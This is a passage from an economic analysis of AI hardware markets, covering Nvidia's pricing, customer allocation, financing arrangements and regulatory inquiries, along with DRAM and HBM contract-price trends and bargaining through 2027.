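The most convincing evidence would come from a change in one large buyer's orders that had nothing to do with the chip market. If a hyperscaler postpones a data centre because its power connection is late, and prices for small buyers then fall, its orders had been keeping those prices up. The equivalent evidence for the waterbed effect would come from a large buyer that wins a discount without changing its volume. If small buyers' prices then rise while demand and capacity stay the same, the discount is a likely cause. Both tests require knowing what different customers paid for the same good at the same time, and most suppliers keep that private.

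## Evidence from company filings: how accelerators are priced and allocated

Nvidia doesn't publish what each customer pays for an accelerator, but as a US-listed company it has to report its revenue, production costs, largest customers and purchase commitments. In the quarter to October 2026, it had revenue of $115.8 billion and kept 74.8% of that after production costs. Hyperscalers accounted for more than half of its data centre revenue. Customers this large might be expected to negotiate a lower margin, so the filings are useful evidence of whether Nvidia or its buyers have more bargaining power.

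### How an accelerator is sold

Accelerators have no published benchmark price like the one against which oil buyers negotiate a differential. Large buyers negotiate the whole price with Nvidia or a server maker, and they rarely buy single chips. Nvidia's newest product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with processors, memory and networking, so the price of one GPU depends partly on how the rack's price is divided among its components.

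Customers plan their orders far ahead. In Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held in November 2025, chief financial officer Colette Kress said the company had "visibility" to half a trillion dollars of revenue from its Blackwell and Rubin generations. The figure covered calendar years 2025 and 2026, so more than a year of the sales still lay ahead.

Visibility into future demand is weaker than a contract. In its quarterly report for the period to July 2026, Nvidia (2026) listed only $3.2 billion of revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year, and it had already billed most of that. The figure excludes contracts of a year or less, so it could miss very large orders for the next twelve months. On the same date, Nvidia had committed $279 billion to its own suppliers, two-thirds of it for after its fiscal year ends in January 2027. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of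 these agreements, but it still seems to have committed to its suppliers for much longer than its customers have committed to it. This leaves Nvidia with much of the risk if demand falls.

Supply currently falls short of demand. On the August 2026 results call, Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028). She expected supply to remain the main limit until at least then, according to 快科技's *英伟达CFO：存储采购成本大涨 供应是限制产能主要瓶颈* (2026). Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said the forecast would have been much higher without that limit.

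When customers want more chips at the going price than Nvidia can make, the company can raise the price until enough of them drop out, or hold the price and choose whom to serve. It appears to do a good deal of choosing. Nvidia tells investors that its pricing "generally does not fluctuate with short-term changes in our costs".

Nvidia hasn't published the rule it uses to allocate accelerators. The first Vera Rubin racks went to CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). CoreWeave and Nebius are neoclouds, smaller than the other three, so Nvidia can't be allocating by size alone. A customer's readiness to install the racks probably matters, since Nvidia lists shortages of land, power and finished buildings among the things that could limit its sales.

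Customers who wanted to skip the queue could buy little from Nvidia's inventory, because the company was accumulating parts and shipping the products it finished. Between January and July 2026, its raw materials rose from $3.8 billion to $11.3 billion, while its finished goods fell from $8.8 billion to $6.9 billion. The remaining finished goods would have lasted 26 days at the July quarter's rate of sales.

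### What buyers have paid

The best-known prices from the 2023 shortage come from resellers. In April 2023, CNBC found at least eight H100s on eBay, at asking prices from just under $40,000 to just under $46,000. Some retailers had earlier offered the same chip for around $36,000. The difference of 11% to 28% is a rough measure of how much extra sellers thought buyers would pay to avoid waiting. Eight listings are a small sample, and nobody knows how many sold.

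Large customers did not buy on eBay, and the price of about $30,000 that *GATE* uses for an H100 is probably closer to what an ordinary business customer paid. That price is a modelling assumption, not a recorded sale. Huang told CNBC in March 2024 that a next-generation Blackwell GPU would cost between $30,000 and $40,000.

That $30,000 to $40,000 range is plausible given estimated production costs. Epoch AI estimated that a B200, a Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to make. The gross margin, or the share of the price left after production costs, would be 79% at $30,000 and 84% at $40,000. Nvidia's margin across all products is about 75%, but those products include racks, networking and gaming cards, some of which presumably have lower margins.

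The most useful public figure on Vera Rubin's price is Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data centre capacity. Kress put it at about $40 billion, 快科技 reported, or $40,000 per kilowatt. Assuming, for illustration, that a rack and its share of the cooling draw 200 kilowatts, Nvidia would receive $8 million per rack, or about $111,000 for each of the rack's 72 GPUs. That amount also covers processors and networking, so the scenarios in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030*, which put the price of a Rubin GPU at $72,000 to $76,000 in 2027, may describe much the same hardware.

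This also explains why quoted prices for accelerators differ so much. One source may give the price of a bare GPU and another the GPU's share of the price of a working rack, which can be far higher even when buyers pay the same amount. There is no standard yet for what an accelerator's price includes, whereas the buyer and seller of a crude oil cargo both know whether the price includes shipping.

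### Direct customers and final buyers

American companies generally disclose any customer that accounts for at least 10% of revenue. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists four such direct customers for the quarter to October 2025, at 22%, 15%, 13% and 11% of revenue, or 61% of the $57 billion total. These direct customers are not necessarily hyperscalers.

The large customers in Nvidia's filings may be intermediaries rather than the companies that use its GPUs. Nvidia's *Segment Information* defines a direct customer as any company that buys from Nvidia, including server makers, distributors, system integrators and cloud companies. An indirect customer gets Nvidia's products through one of these. An assembler that builds racks for five cloud companies can therefore appear as a customer with 22% of revenue, although it uses no GPUs itself. A cloud company that buys 15% of Nvidia's output through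 three assemblers may not appear at all.

The July 2026 report shows how unstable the figures are. Three direct customers made up 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue over the first half of its fiscal year, but only one customer was above 10% in the second quarter. At least one of the two largest must therefore have fallen below 10% that quarter, after supplying about a fifth or more of revenue in the first. With demand above supply, it's more likely that work moved from one assembler to another than that a hyperscaler cut its orders so sharply.

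Nvidia's breakdown by country has the same flaw, because it is based on where the direct customer is headquartered. Revenue from companies based in Taiwan, home to many of the largest server makers, tripled from $8.9 billion to $27 billion in the year to the July 2026 quarter. Most of the servers these companies built were presumably for data centres elsewhere.

The split between hyperscalers and other customers is more useful because it sorts sales by type of customer. Nvidia calls the other customers "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", a group that includes neoclouds, AI laboratories, ordinary companies and governments.

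| Quarter to | Revenue, $bn | Gross margin | Hyperscalers, $bn | Other data centre customers, $bn | Promised to suppliers, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 46.7 | 72.4% | 24.2 | 16.9 | |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 73.4% | about 35 | about 16 | |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 74.9% | 43.1 | 32.2 | 119 |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 75.0% | 48.7 | 40.3 | 279 |
| October 2026 | 115.8 | 74.8% | 60.1 | 47.5 | 390 |

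The two customer figures for October 2025 are calculated from the growth rates that Nvidia reported a year later. Hyperscalers' share of data centre revenue fell from about 69% in that quarter to 56% in October 2026, so Nvidia appears to depend less on its largest customers than it did.

Some of that change may reflect how Nvidia classifies its customers. Nvidia attributes part of the growth in the second group to hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds, so a GPU can count as a sale to a small customer but be used by a large one. In the July quarter, Nvidia also moved one company from the second group to the first after the company changed its business model. Nvidia restated the earlier figures to match, but the fact that one company can shift the totals is a sign of how concentrated demand is.

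### Who owns the capacity

Epoch AI estimates that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is higher than the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales. Much of the difference comes from Google and Amazon, which also install accelerators of their own design that Nvidia's sales don't include. The estimate also includes Oracle and covers all computing power installed so far rather than one quarter's purchases.

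Some companies also use GPUs they don't own. Nvidia estimates that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Such a company may own few GPUs and still decide where tens of thousands of them go. For a single rack, the company that pays Nvidia can thus be an assembler, the owner a cloud company and the user a laboratory.

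A buyer's leverage against Nvidia depends on whether it can choose a different chip. The assembler usually can't, because it builds what its client has ordered. A hyperscaler can when the rack is for its own models, but if it rents the rack to customers whose software runs on Nvidia's chips, it has to buy what they want. Because these customers control much of the five companies' demand, 71% probably overstates how much of the market the companies can use as leverage.

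### From memory costs to accelerator prices

Nvidia is also one of the large buyers in this market. Its commitments to suppliers, which it says are primarily for memory and manufacturing facilities, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July. The July figure was nearly twelve times that quarter's cost of production, or almost three years' worth of supplies at that rate of spending. By October, the commitments had reached $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

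Nvidia doesn't disclose how much of this is memory, or how much of the increase reflects higher prices rather than larger volumes. It had scheduled $92 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027, $87 billion for fiscal 2028, $88 billion for fiscal 2029, and only $12 billion after that. A buyer that could wait for memory to get cheaper would be unlikely to commit for three years during a shortage. Under the test set out earlier, these long commitments indicate that Nvidia is racing to secure scarce supply.

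Until recently, higher memory costs had little effect on Nvidia's margin. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) forecast a margin of 74.0%, plus or minus half a percentage point, for the October quarter, and it later reported 74.8%. It has forecast a much larger fall, to between 71% and 72%, for the quarter ending in January 2027.

A lower margin percentage doesn't show that customers have refused to pay more. A product that sells for $100 and costs $25.20 to make has the October margin. If the cost rises 13% to $28.50 and the price stays at $100, the margin drops to 71.5% and Nvidia absorbs the whole increase. But the margin also drops to 71.5% if the cost rises by $4.60 and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount. Customers then pay the whole increase, and Nvidia earns the same number of dollars on each sale.

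The forecast fits either reading. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion at a 71.5% gross margin in the January quarter, which has fourteen weeks instead of thirteen. That gives a gross profit of about $6.6 billion a week, compared with $6.7 billion in the October quarter, on slightly higher weekly sales. The product mix is also changing. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of revenue in its first quarter on sale, and a new product may cost more to make at first.

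Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028. This almost certainly means higher prices. Customers would then pay for the memory shortage with a delay, because Nvidia holds its prices for a while before resetting them, whereas DRAM contract prices often change every quarter.

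A large rise in memory prices needn't raise accelerator prices by the same percentage. On Epoch AI's figures, HBM was about 45% of the cost of making a B200. If production costs are a quarter of the selling price, HBM is about 11% of that price. If the price of HBM doubled, Nvidia would need to raise its own price by about 11% to recover the added cost, or by about 45% to keep its margin at 75%. How much of the larger increase customers would accept depends on what else they could buy.

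### Chips of their own, AMD and payment in shares

A hyperscaler's most credible alternative to Nvidia's GPUs is an accelerator it designs itself. Google has its TPU and Amazon its Trainium, and both companies also supply outside customers. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs through Google's cloud, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic was already training and running models on Trainium chips at Amazon. A customer that can move work between three kinds of chip can credibly threaten to buy fewer GPUs if Nvidia quotes a high price, even if it never does so.

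In the bargaining formula from the previous section, a chip like this lowers the most the buyer would pay Nvidia. The saving is largest for companies with very large workloads, because designing a chip costs about the same whether the company makes ten thousand or a million.

The shortage weakens this threat, because a hyperscaler can threaten to build more of its own chips only if it can get the parts. TPUs and Trainium chips also need HBM and advanced packaging, so Google and Amazon have to compete with Nvidia for both. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers secure its own supply, but they may also leave less for its customers' chips and so strengthen its position against cloud companies. The filings don't establish that Nvidia intended this, and a company that expects 70% growth would have to secure memory anyway.

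In October 2025 AMD, the main rival that sells GPUs to any buyer, agreed to supply OpenAI with six gigawatts of GPUs. It went further than a price cut by also giving OpenAI a warrant, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI receives this right in stages, as it deploys the GPUs and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. At a share price of $200, the whole warrant would be worth about $32 billion, or over $5 billion per gigawatt.

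To the buyer, this works like a rebate that grows if the deal makes AMD more valuable. It also makes the effective price very hard to state, because OpenAI's net cost per GPU depends on AMD's later share price, while the invoice price does not. A smaller customer that learned the invoice price would still not know what OpenAI had paid. It could hardly demand the same rebate either, because an order for a thousand GPUs doesn't move AMD's share price.

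In the July 2026 quarter, Nvidia received warrants, which it valued at $824 million, to buy shares in publicly traded companies. It doesn't name the companies or say what they got in return, so they may not be customers. If they are, Nvidia, the market leader, is getting something extra from its customers, while AMD, the challenger, is giving warrants to a large buyer to take its chips.

Nvidia also paid $2.9 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 in connection with a non-exclusive licence from Groq, a company that designed its own chips for running AI models. Nvidia now sells an accelerator under the Groq name, so a buyer looking for a cheaper alternative for that work may still end up buying from Nvidia.

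### Nvidia as its customers' financier

Nvidia gives its largest buyers more time to pay than others get. Payment is generally due shortly after delivery, but customers with investment-grade credit ratings can get between 90 days and a year for large data centres. Customers owed Nvidia $40.7 billion in April, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). By July they owed $63.1 billion, up 55% in a quarter when revenue grew 18%. Nvidia attributes the increase over the half-year to longer payment terms on large agreements with investment-grade customers.

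Other customers paid before delivery. Nvidia received $15.6 billion of customer advances in the first half of fiscal 2027, about twice as much as a year earlier and equal to 9% of revenue. It doesn't disclose who paid them. If they were mainly customers with weak credit, a neocloud and a hyperscaler could pay the same price for the same rack but have quite different costs once financing is included, because the neocloud would pay before delivery and the hyperscaler afterward.

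Nvidia offers other kinds of help to customers that can't borrow cheaply. The table shows Nvidia's position at the end of July 2026, plus a guarantee it signed in August.

| Arrangement | Amount, $bn | What the customer or partner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Shares that Nvidia already holds | 99 | Money to build or buy with |
| Further share purchases that Nvidia has promised | 25 | The same, under certain conditions |
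| Promises to rent capacity from neoclouds | 36 | A buyer for hours that nobody else takes |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' data centre leases | up to 3.5 | A landlord willing to sign |
| Data centre leases that Nvidia plans to pass on | 20 | A building with power |
| Guarantee of leases for OpenAI in Ohio | up to 105 | 4.25 gigawatts of data centre space |

Not all of the shares are in customers, and the amounts shouldn't be added together, because a guarantee costs nothing unless somebody defaults.

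Nvidia's rental promises, which typically last six years, guarantee a neocloud a minimum income. Suppose Nvidia has agreed to pay $3 per GPU-hour. If the market price is $4, the neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia and sell to others. If the price falls to $2, Nvidia takes the unsold hours at $3. Because the neocloud can show its bank this minimum income, it can borrow to buy more GPUs. Under certain conditions, Nvidia also receives a share of what the neocloud earns from other customers. The weakness is that Nvidia would have to pay most when GPU-hours are cheap and plentiful, which is also when it would be selling fewer GPUs.

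Under the Ohio guarantee, the site that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI under 20-year leases must use Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions. At $40 billion per gigawatt, filling it would bring Nvidia about $170 billion, though the first phase isn't due until fiscal 2029 and later hardware will have a different price. If the chance of having to pay the full $105 billion were 5%, the guarantee would have an expected cost of $5.25 billion, comparable to a 3% discount on those sales. Unlike a discount, it doesn't change the price of a rack, and it largely excludes AMD's and Google's chips from the site.

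Critics often call such deals circular because Nvidia's money can return to it as revenue. Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on shares in the first half of fiscal 2027, equal to 24% of its revenue for the period, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. The objection would be strong in a glut. If a start-up received $10 billion from Nvidia and spent it on Nvidia's racks, Nvidia would get the full amount back as revenue. It would have acquired its stake in exchange for racks that cost $2.5 billion to make and that it couldn't otherwise sell.

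In a shortage, another customer would have bought the same racks, so Nvidia's investment in a customer adds little to total sales this year and mostly changes who gets the GPUs. Nvidia presents its support as a way to reach customers who have demand but lack the credit to meet it. The support also gives Nvidia more customers that don't design their own chips, which makes it less dependent on those that do. Neoclouds and AI laboratories benefit from this support, but they get it through a relationship with the seller, whereas buyers in a commodity market would need only money.

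Nvidia wants to extend the model with outside investors' money. In August 2026 it announced plans with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure over time, though the parties had signed only preliminary agreements. If the plans succeed, smaller buyers will find it easier to pay for GPUs, but the funding won't itself increase the memory supply, so some of it may only raise memory prices.

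### Competition inquiries

Regulators have noticed that Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips. Nvidia says competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have sent it broad requests for information about its GPU sales, its efforts to allocate supply, its investments in companies that develop AI models, and its agreements with customers and suppliers. The requests are not accusations, but Nvidia expects more of them and warns that they could harm its relationships with customers and suppliers.

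In September 2024, Bloomberg reported that US Department of Justice officials worried that Nvidia made it hard to switch suppliers and penalised buyers who didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia replied that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. It also denied having received a subpoena. If Nvidia did make buyers wait longer because they also ordered from AMD, every alternative described earlier would be worth less to them, since using it would put their supply of Nvidia GPUs at risk. No authority has published a finding that this happened.

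France's competition authority is asking whether gaming GPUs and data centre GPUs are separate product categories. Competition cases often depend on such definitions, because a company's share of a narrow market can be far larger than its share of a broad one. In its public comment on the inquiry, Nvidia discusses export controls, which could affect gaming products if the answer were unfavourable to the company.

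China has gone furthest, with its regulator publishing a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the conditions under which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. According to Nvidia, the regulator objected that the company had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them weaker products. Nvidia says American export controls required it to do so. Because a government imposed this difference in treatment, the case provides little evidence of how Nvidia treats buyers when it's free to choose.

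### Do margins near 75% fit strong buyer power?

A 75% margin means prices average four times production costs, so large buyers haven't pushed Nvidia's prices close to cost. The margin was slightly higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, although Google and Amazon were by then selling their own chips on a large scale. The full-year margin fell from 75.5% in fiscal 2025 to 71.3% in fiscal 2026 by Nvidia's preferred measure, but about two points of that drop came from a $4.5 billion charge linked to chips it could no longer export to China.

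But a buyer can have power even when the seller's margin is high. Suppose a rack costs 25 to make, Nvidia charges 100, and the rack is worth 175 to a hyperscaler. Each side gains 75. If another customer would pay 95 for the same rack, Nvidia gains only 5 more by selling to the hyperscaler, which still gains 75. By that measure, the hyperscaler gets most of the gain from the deal, even though Nvidia's margin is 75% in both cases.

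The unmet demand suggests that Nvidia charges less than it could, because a seller with complete power over its customers would raise prices until nobody was left waiting. Nvidia may hold back because it doesn't want to drive hyperscalers towards their own chips, because it expects to deal with the same customers for decades, or because it worries about regulators. The first reason would be a form of buyer power, though it would come from the threat of leaving rather than the size of the order.

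On balance, I think the filings are consistent with Nvidia setting the price level and making concessions on other terms. It gives its strongest customers up to a year to pay, guarantees leases for others, and lets most customers avoid long contracts. These concessions are worth money to customers but don't appear as lower prices. A clearer test will come when memory is plentiful again and customers no longer have to queue. If Nvidia's margin stays near 75% then, the chips that customers design themselves haven't given them much bargaining power.

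### What outsiders can't learn from the filings

None of these documents discloses the price each customer pays, and averages don't reveal it. If hyperscalers paid 10% less than everyone else for the same racks, and production costs were a quarter of the full price, Nvidia's margin would be 72% on sales to them and 75% on the rest. Given the hyperscalers' share of sales, the overall margin would be about 73.4%, or 1.6 points lower than with no discount. Changes in the product mix also move the margin by that much, so Nvidia's accounts would not reveal the discount, even though it would be decisive for a neocloud competing with Microsoft.

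Nvidia also reports its revenue but not the number of GPUs it sells, so an increase in revenue from one group of customers may mean more chips, newer chips or higher prices. Google and Amazon install TPUs and Trainium chips in their own data centres, so there is often no sale to report and no price, only a cost known to the companies.

A new American accounting rule will require Nvidia to disclose how much it spends on inventory each year, beginning with its annual report for fiscal 2028. Analysts will then be able to compare the rising cost of parts with revenue more directly, but the rule doesn't require a breakdown by customer.

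## Evidence from contract-price surveys: memory and high-bandwidth memory

Outsiders can follow the price of ordinary memory far more closely than the price of an accelerator. Research firms publish the open-market price of a standard DDR5 chip and the quarterly change in what large buyers pay. High-bandwidth memory has no such public price, although the same three companies lead in both products and can make either in much of the same factory space.

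According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm whose surveys the memory industry follows closely, the price of conventional DRAM rose about sixfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the fourth quarter of 2026. HBM prices have lagged because buyers agreed most of their 2026 prices before the steepest part of that rise, and they are only catching up in the contracts for 2027.

### Two products from one wafer

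The industry body JEDEC sets the speeds, voltage and pin layout of DDR5, so a server module from Samsung fits the same slot as one from Micron. Large buyers still test and approve a new part before ordering it in bulk, and Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) mention several approvals of a new DDR5 chip by computer makers. Once a part is approved, a buyer can move orders between suppliers without redesigning anything.

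JEDEC also publishes a standard for each generation of HBM, but it specifies much less of the product. The HBM4 standard provides for speeds of up to 8 gigabits per second on each connection, while Micron sells stacks that run at over 11. The makers also differ in how they produce the bottom layer of the stack, which handles the signals. Micron makes its own, while SK Hynix relies on TSMC's processes, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월 가격 협상도 주도*. An accelerator designer therefore has to test each maker's stacks with its own chip, and a bad stack can ruin the whole package. Micron is already working with customers on customised versions of the next generation, HBM4E, which will be even harder to replace with another maker's.

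A chip designer that has approved several memory suppliers has some choice among them, but only when they have HBM stacks to spare. Micron began shipping HBM4 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin in March 2026 (S&P Global, 2026), so Nvidia doesn't depend on SK Hynix alone.

Buyers of conventional DRAM have usually negotiated every quarter, whereas HBM customers mostly fix price and volume for a calendar year. By December 2025, Micron had agreed on price and volume for its entire 2026 HBM supply.

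### What a published memory price measures

TrendForce compiles its contract prices by surveying suppliers and buyers. It doesn't see every invoice, and it reports each quarter's change as a range. Negotiations often continue into the quarter they cover, so a forecast for that quarter can be partly a report on unfinished talks. For example, when TrendForce published *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) at the end of October, buyers and sellers were still negotiating prices for October to December.

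Spot prices come from smaller deals for prompt delivery, typically among distributors and firms that assemble modules. Some days hardly anyone trades. In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) reported that quotes for older DDR4 chips were rising but few buyers accepted them, and that the DDR5 market was quiet. When few deals close, a higher quote mainly reflects what sellers hope to get.

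Spot and contract prices influence each other because each market is an alternative to the other. If spot prices are well above contract prices, a memory maker can credibly tell a contract buyer that someone else would pay more, and the next contract price rises. If spot prices are well below contract prices, buyers take as little as their contracts allow and buy the rest on the spot market. The link is loose because a hyperscaler needs far more memory than the spot market can supply, so a large gap can last for months in a shortage.

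There are also two average prices, one for conventional DRAM and one that includes HBM. The average that includes HBM can rise without any change in prices if HBM's share of shipments grows. For example, if HBM costs four times as much per bit as conventional DRAM and its share grows from 6% to 8%, the average price per bit rises 5%, from 1.18 to 1.24 times the conventional price. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) listed forecasts for the end of 2025 in which the average with HBM rose five percentage points more than the average without it. A shift in shipments toward HBM probably explains some of that gap.

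### Six times the price in five quarters

As late as September 2025, TrendForce expected DRAM prices to fall in the first half of 2026. It first forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 8–13% in the fourth quarter of 2025. On 29 October it raised this to 18–23%, and by late November it expected 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025). In February 2026, TrendForce reported an actual rise of 45–50%.

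During the talks, cloud companies began buying memory for general-purpose servers as well as AI servers. TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) attributed the price jump to their "aggressive additional orders". These orders fit competition for scarce supply much better than restraint by large buyers, because a buyer trying to hold the price down would not add to its orders during negotiations.

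The pattern repeated on a larger scale in the first quarter of 2026. StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* gave an initial forecast of a 55–60% price increase and described American cloud companies locking in capacity, which left other buyers to accept higher prices. EMSNow's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* reported that TrendForce later raised the forecast to 90–95% and expected PC memory prices to at least double that quarter. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) projected a further increase of 58–63% for the second quarter.

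Price increases then slowed. In July, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026), from TrendForce's memory price service, gave two main reasons: makers of phones and PCs could not afford much more, and long-term agreements now governed part of what cloud companies bought. TrendForce forecast a rise of 13–18% for the third quarter and, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), 10–15% for the fourth. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* reports that TrendForce presented its 2027 estimates in Seoul on 18 November, and that the estimated increases get smaller through the year.

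| Quarter | First forecast | Latest forecast or outcome | Price level (Q3 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 8–13% | 45–50% | 148 |
| Q1 2026 | 55–60% | 90–95% | 284 |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% | 58–63% | 456 |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% | 526 |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% | 10–15% | 592 |
| Q1 2027 | 5–10% | 5–10% | 637 |
| Q2 2027 | 3–8% | 3–8% | 672 |
| Q3 2027 | 0–5% | 0–5% | 688 |
| Q4 2027 | 0–5% | 0–5% | 706 |

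The last column multiplies the midpoints together, so it's only a rough guide to the price level. If TrendForce is right, DRAM will still cost about a fifth more at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026, even with slower increases.

Other figures for 2026 are much higher. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites press reports, relayed by TrendForce, of rises of about 80%, 40% and 20% in the second, third and fourth quarters. Compounding these rises would put the fourth quarter of 2026 at about 860, not 592.

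Company accounts don't settle which figure is closer. Micron reported in *MU Q3 2026 Earnings* that its DRAM prices rose by a little over 60% between the winter and the spring of 2026, which is similar to TrendForce's forecast. But Micron's average includes HBM at prices it had fixed for the year. If HBM had been a fifth of its DRAM revenue beforehand, a 62% rise in the average would require the other prices to rise by about 78%. Industry revenue grew only 24.5% in the third quarter, which suggests a smaller rise. If prices had risen 40%, makers would have shipped about 11% less.

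At the end of 2025, DRAM contract prices rose 45–50%, but industry revenue rose only 29.4%, to $53.6 billion, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). Either the industry shipped about 12% less or many customers were still paying earlier prices. Micron's accounts support the second explanation, because in its September–November quarter shipments rose slightly and its average DRAM price rose only about 20%. The headline survey figure seems to track newly negotiated prices better than what the average customer pays, and it doesn't show which customers pay the new prices.

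### Three bits for one

HBM takes far more silicon per bit than DDR5. The dies are larger, partly to make room for the many connections that give HBM its speed, and a higher share of them fail. Micron puts the trade ratio at three to one, meaning that the wafer area needed for one gigabit of HBM could produce three gigabits of DDR5. Micron expects the ratio to rise with each generation.

If a maker has W wafers, uses a share h of them for HBM and faces a trade ratio of r, its output is

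conventional bits = W × (1 − h)

HBM bits = W × h ÷ r

where one unit is what a wafer of conventional DRAM holds. With 100 wafers, 18% of them for HBM and a ratio of 3, the maker produces 82 units of conventional DRAM and 6 of HBM. If it raises HBM's share to 30%, it makes 70 units of conventional DRAM and 10 of HBM. Buyers of servers, phones and PCs lose 12 units so that accelerators can have four more. To restore the 82 units without cutting HBM, the maker would need 112 wafers, or 12% more capacity.

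Those shares are TrendForce's estimates for the three big makers at the end of 2025 and 2027, from DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026). The same analysis also estimates HBM's share of bits, which can be used to check Micron's ratio.

| End of year | HBM's share of wafers | HBM's share of bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
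| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

The implied ratio is close to Micron's, though the shares are rounded and the last two years were forecasts. At that ratio, HBM can take nearly a quarter of the wafers while making up about a tenth of the world's memory bits. A few accelerator designers buy almost all HBM, so their orders affect the supply of ordinary PC modules even if they never buy any.

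A maker can also use the trade ratio to decide which product to prefer. At a ratio of 3, HBM must sell for three times as much per bit as DDR5 to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and somewhat more to cover the extra cost of stacking and testing. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3E, then the main generation, cost over four times as much per bit as DDR5, so a wafer of HBM brought in over a third more revenue than a wafer of DDR5. If the price of DDR5 doubled while the price of HBM stayed the same, HBM would cost only about twice as much per bit, and a wafer of it would bring in about a third less than a wafer of DDR5.

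That reversal happened in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce estimated revenue per wafer from die size, the share of working chips and the price per gigabit, and found that 64-gigabyte DDR5 server modules had overtaken HBM. Micron's accounts show the change too. Its cloud division, which sells its HBM, had a gross margin of 66% in the quarter to November 2025, compared with 54% for the phone and PC division. Two quarters later, the cloud division's margin was 83% and the phone and PC division's was 87%.

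### The HBM talks for 2027

HBM buyers had more bargaining power than sellers when negotiations for 2026 began. Three makers were competing to sell HBM3E, customers had ample stocks, and early prices for 2026 were well below those for 2025, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. The market shifted in sellers' favor in the third quarter of 2025. Because HBM contracts usually run for a year, accelerator designers paid prices that did not reflect the shortage, while buyers of conventional DRAM faced large price increases every quarter.

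By the time talks over 2027 began in the spring, the makers had a good alternative to selling HBM, which was to make conventional DRAM. In the bargaining formula used earlier, the lowest price a seller will accept is what it could earn elsewhere. Suppose DDR5 sells for $0.50 per gigabit and a wafer yields a third as many gigabits of HBM as of DDR5. HBM then has to sell for at least $1.50 per gigabit, ignoring stacking costs. If DDR5 rises to $1, the minimum rises to $3, although HBM costs no more to make. Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* describes the makers' resulting threat to move capacity to conventional DRAM if a customer refuses their HBM price.

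The maximum price buyers would pay probably rose too. In August, TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cited reports that Nvidia would pass higher costs on to its customers. It also cited analysts who thought this would make Nvidia less resistant to higher HBM prices.

Forecasts of 2027 HBM prices rose through the summer, as DRAM forecasts had a year earlier. *HBM prices set to double in 2027 as AI demand and supply* (Han, 2026) quoted industry sources in July who thought prices could more than double. Of the analysts TrendForce cited in August, some expected an increase of over 50%, and the bank UBS expected about 79%. By October, TrendForce forecast an average 2027 price of $3.84 per gigabit, up 121% from $1.74 in 2026. At those prices, the HBM in an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would cost about $8,850, up from about $4,000.

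The two sides have now settled much of this. On 28 October, SK Hynix said it had agreed 2027 volumes and prices with its main customers, and that HBM's margins would move significantly closer to those of conventional DRAM (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*). Micron had described its own agreements in similar terms a month earlier. Both companies describe the gap as narrowing rather than disappearing, so HBM customers may still be underpaying for each wafer compared with DDR5 buyers.

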